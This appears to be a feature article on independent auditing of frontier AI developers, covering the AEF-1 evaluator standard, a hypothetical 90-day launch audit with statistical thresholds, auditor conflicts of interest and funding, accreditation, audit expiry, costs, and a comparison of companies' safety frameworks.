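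According to Brundage et al., AEF-1 requires evaluators to be independent and to disclose conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the developer. Their payment may not depend on the result, and they must be free to choose their own methods, including what counts as success or failure. The standard also covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication.

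The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The standard may be most useful in negotiation, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms should find much the same terms at the next. But the evaluators wrote the standard that applies to them, and they need the developers' goodwill. Brundage and his co-authors want outside watchdogs to check published assessments against AEF-1.

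### Ninety days to a launch

A hypothetical release shows how these pieces could fit together. On day 1, a company is still training a model that it plans to launch on day 90. The company's main worry is that the model could help people break into computer networks.

| Day | What happens | What is then settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company signs with an auditor and names the board committee that can delay the launch | Scope, access, fee, publication terms and the committee's power |
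| 15 | The auditor's accounts open, and its staff rehearse on the company's current model | Who has access and when it ends |
| 30 | The auditor registers its plan and seals the test questions | Scoring, thresholds and the rule on repeat tests |
| 40 | The auditor tries the tests on an early version of the model | Technical settings, with any change to the plan on record |
| 50 | The company hands over the finished model, with and without safeguards | The version under test |
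| 78 | Testing ends after 20 business days | The data |
| 80 | The auditor reports to the company and the committee at the same moment | The finding |
| 87 | The committee gives its decision and reasons in writing | Launch, restriction or delay |
| 90 | Planned launch | The conditions under which the audit stays valid |

The plan provides for 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network with the model's safeguards off. Four or more successes cross the threshold, and the company must then show that its safeguards hold against a separate team that spends two weeks attacking them.

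The auditor chose these numbers knowing what errors they would produce. A model that truly succeeds 10% of the time would cross the line by luck in about 13% of tests. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would slip under it in about 11%. (The British institute's ten attempts with Claude Mythos Preview left far more room for doubt.)

On day 80, ten days before launch, the auditor reports five successes. Under the contract, the launch date lapses at once, so stopping the launch doesn't depend on someone being willing to cancel it. The company gets three days to point out factual errors, such as a badly configured test network, but it may not raise the threshold to six.

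The company may ask for another 20 attempts, but the plan requires the auditor to pool them with the first 20 and apply a threshold of 8 in 40. If the company could rely on the better of two runs, a model with a 30% success rate would avoid an adverse result 20% of the time. With pooling, it does so about 6% of the time. In this case the second run produces four successes, for a total of nine, so the original result stands.

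The company needs a week to strengthen its filters, and the outside team then attacks them for two weeks. The committee takes three days to decide. If the safeguards hold, the model can be released on day 104, two weeks late. The plan could also allow a limited release in the meantime, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 for about 20 partners, if it sets out in advance who qualifies.

A two-week delay is bearable, but the company would have been better off learning of the problem on day 40. An early version that succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts is a good reason to start work on the filters then. A company on this schedule is also tempted to plan a large publicity campaign for day 90, which makes bad news on day 80 especially expensive.

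The contract is a weak barrier if the company decides to launch anyway, because the company and its auditor can agree to amend the terms, or the company can break them and pay damages. The threshold has more force if somebody else relies on it. The company could file the plan with the European AI Office, or an insurer could make its cover depend on the committee's decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* contains no rule that an audit must hold up a release. It relies mainly on pressure from customers, insurers and government buyers, and leaves open which companies the law should require to have an audit.

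### The client pays

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records and report on them publicly. But Brundage et al. cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of how audits fail when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. They add that conflicts of interest persisted after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American reform that followed Enron.

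Accountants limit the danger of depending on one client by tracking that client's share of the firm's income, typically against a benchmark of 10% or 15% of annual fees. This is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor that serves only five developers, equally, gets 20% of its income from each. To bring each below 10%, it would have to earn more than half of its income elsewhere. That other income could not come from consulting for the same five companies, because the proposal would strictly limit selling other services to a company under audit.

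Even when fees can't depend on the result, as under AEF-1 and California's SB 813, the auditor still has an interest in being hired again. The co-authors wanted progress before the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the client, but the accord's auditors will start work under contracts that each company signs with an auditor of its choice.

A pooled fund is one alternative. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum recruiting the founding members and raising the initial money. A company's payment would then no longer be tied to a particular finding. But the forum belongs to the developers, so a fund under its control could still favour assessors whom the industry likes. Kalkar and colleagues' proposed compulsory fund, with a separate administrator,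 would avoid this problem but would need a law.

### Lenient auditors and checklists

A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and his co-authors propose several remedies familiar from financial auditing: public disclosure of contract terms, waiting periods before people move between an auditor and its client, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the client. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in finance. It would also discourage a respectable firm from lending its name to a subcontractor's work.

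The most ambitious remedy is a body that oversees the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created to supervise the auditors of American listed companies. An AI version would be a nonprofit that sets standards, inspects audits and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A government would approve its standards, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a good share of its board seats. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete for staff.

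California's agency will do part of this from 2028, but the overseer in this proposal would also examine the audits. One method is to have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access and compare the conclusions. This is a strong test, but it exposes the company's secrets to more people.

Accreditation would have a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could still do technical work under an accredited lead.

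Accreditation by itself would not stop audits from becoming checklists. Once a company knows which measure counts, it has a reason to improve the measure instead of the underlying safety (Goodhart's law). Standards also take years to revise, while models change in months. One proposal is to fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. Auditors would also probe for weaknesses as security testers do, and could widen the inquiry when they find something. Illinois's yearly compliance audit looks particularly vulnerable to box-ticking.

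Accountants also have a problem that readers of system cards will recognize. Much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less. The four levels are meant to make explicit what auditors promise, but they help only people who know what the levels mean, and an advertisement that says "independently audited" will look the same at AAL-1 and AAL-3.

### Findings that expire

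An audit of a system that changes every week can become misleading within days. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that an AI system can produce different outputs from the same input, so a single test cannot verify it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If the company materially changed one of them, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it again. In the invented release, giving the model a new network-scanning tool on day 120 would suspend the audit's conclusion about hacking, but a new colour scheme would not.

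The hard cases lie in between, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has agreed how large a change should count. If the rule is too strict, the company will be permanently under review and may put off useful security fixes. If it is too loose, the certificate will become outdated while still looking valid.

### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

The co-authors estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, which looks low for work that requires several teams with continuous access. Even $10 million would be 1% of the $1 billion in AI spending that makes a developer "large" under the FRONTIER Act. Staff time and delay will burden developers more than the fee. A company that takes on these burdens alone also loses ground to rivals that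 don't, which is the best argument for making audits compulsory.

The objection about secrecy is stronger at the higher levels, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what a rival would most like to have. Some safeguards are well established, such as background checks, work on company premises and splitting the secrets among different auditors. Others are experimental, such as zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that lets a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else. Brundage and his co-authors concede that this technique is not yet efficient enough for practical use at scale.

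Qualified auditors are scarce, and many hold shares in the companies that need auditing. Former employees of private companies can't always sell their shares quickly. The proposal would let such people do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no financial stake in the company, and would train academics to fill some of the gap. Small audit firms may also avoid the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, so the proposal includes limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. The protection has to be narrow, or neither the developer nor the auditor will be held responsible for harm.

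Governments could do the audits themselves, as the Institute for Security and Technology suggested. Brundage and his co-authors prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire experts and partly to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI.

### What there is to audit against

An auditor needs standards, and the main ones available are the developers' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

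The gaps are in areas an auditor would need to rely on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. If a company promises only that it may consider a pause, an auditor will find it compliant whether or not it pauses.

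The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document does badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Two of the six researchers are co-authors of the audit proposal and presumably already wanted stricter frameworks. Some companies have since rewritten their frameworks, including Anthropic in February 2026. But anyone can check the ratings, because the researchers published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

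They also calculated that a company adopting the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each point would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Until an outside body writes a standard, auditors could start from that combined set of commitments, since at least one company has already made each of them.
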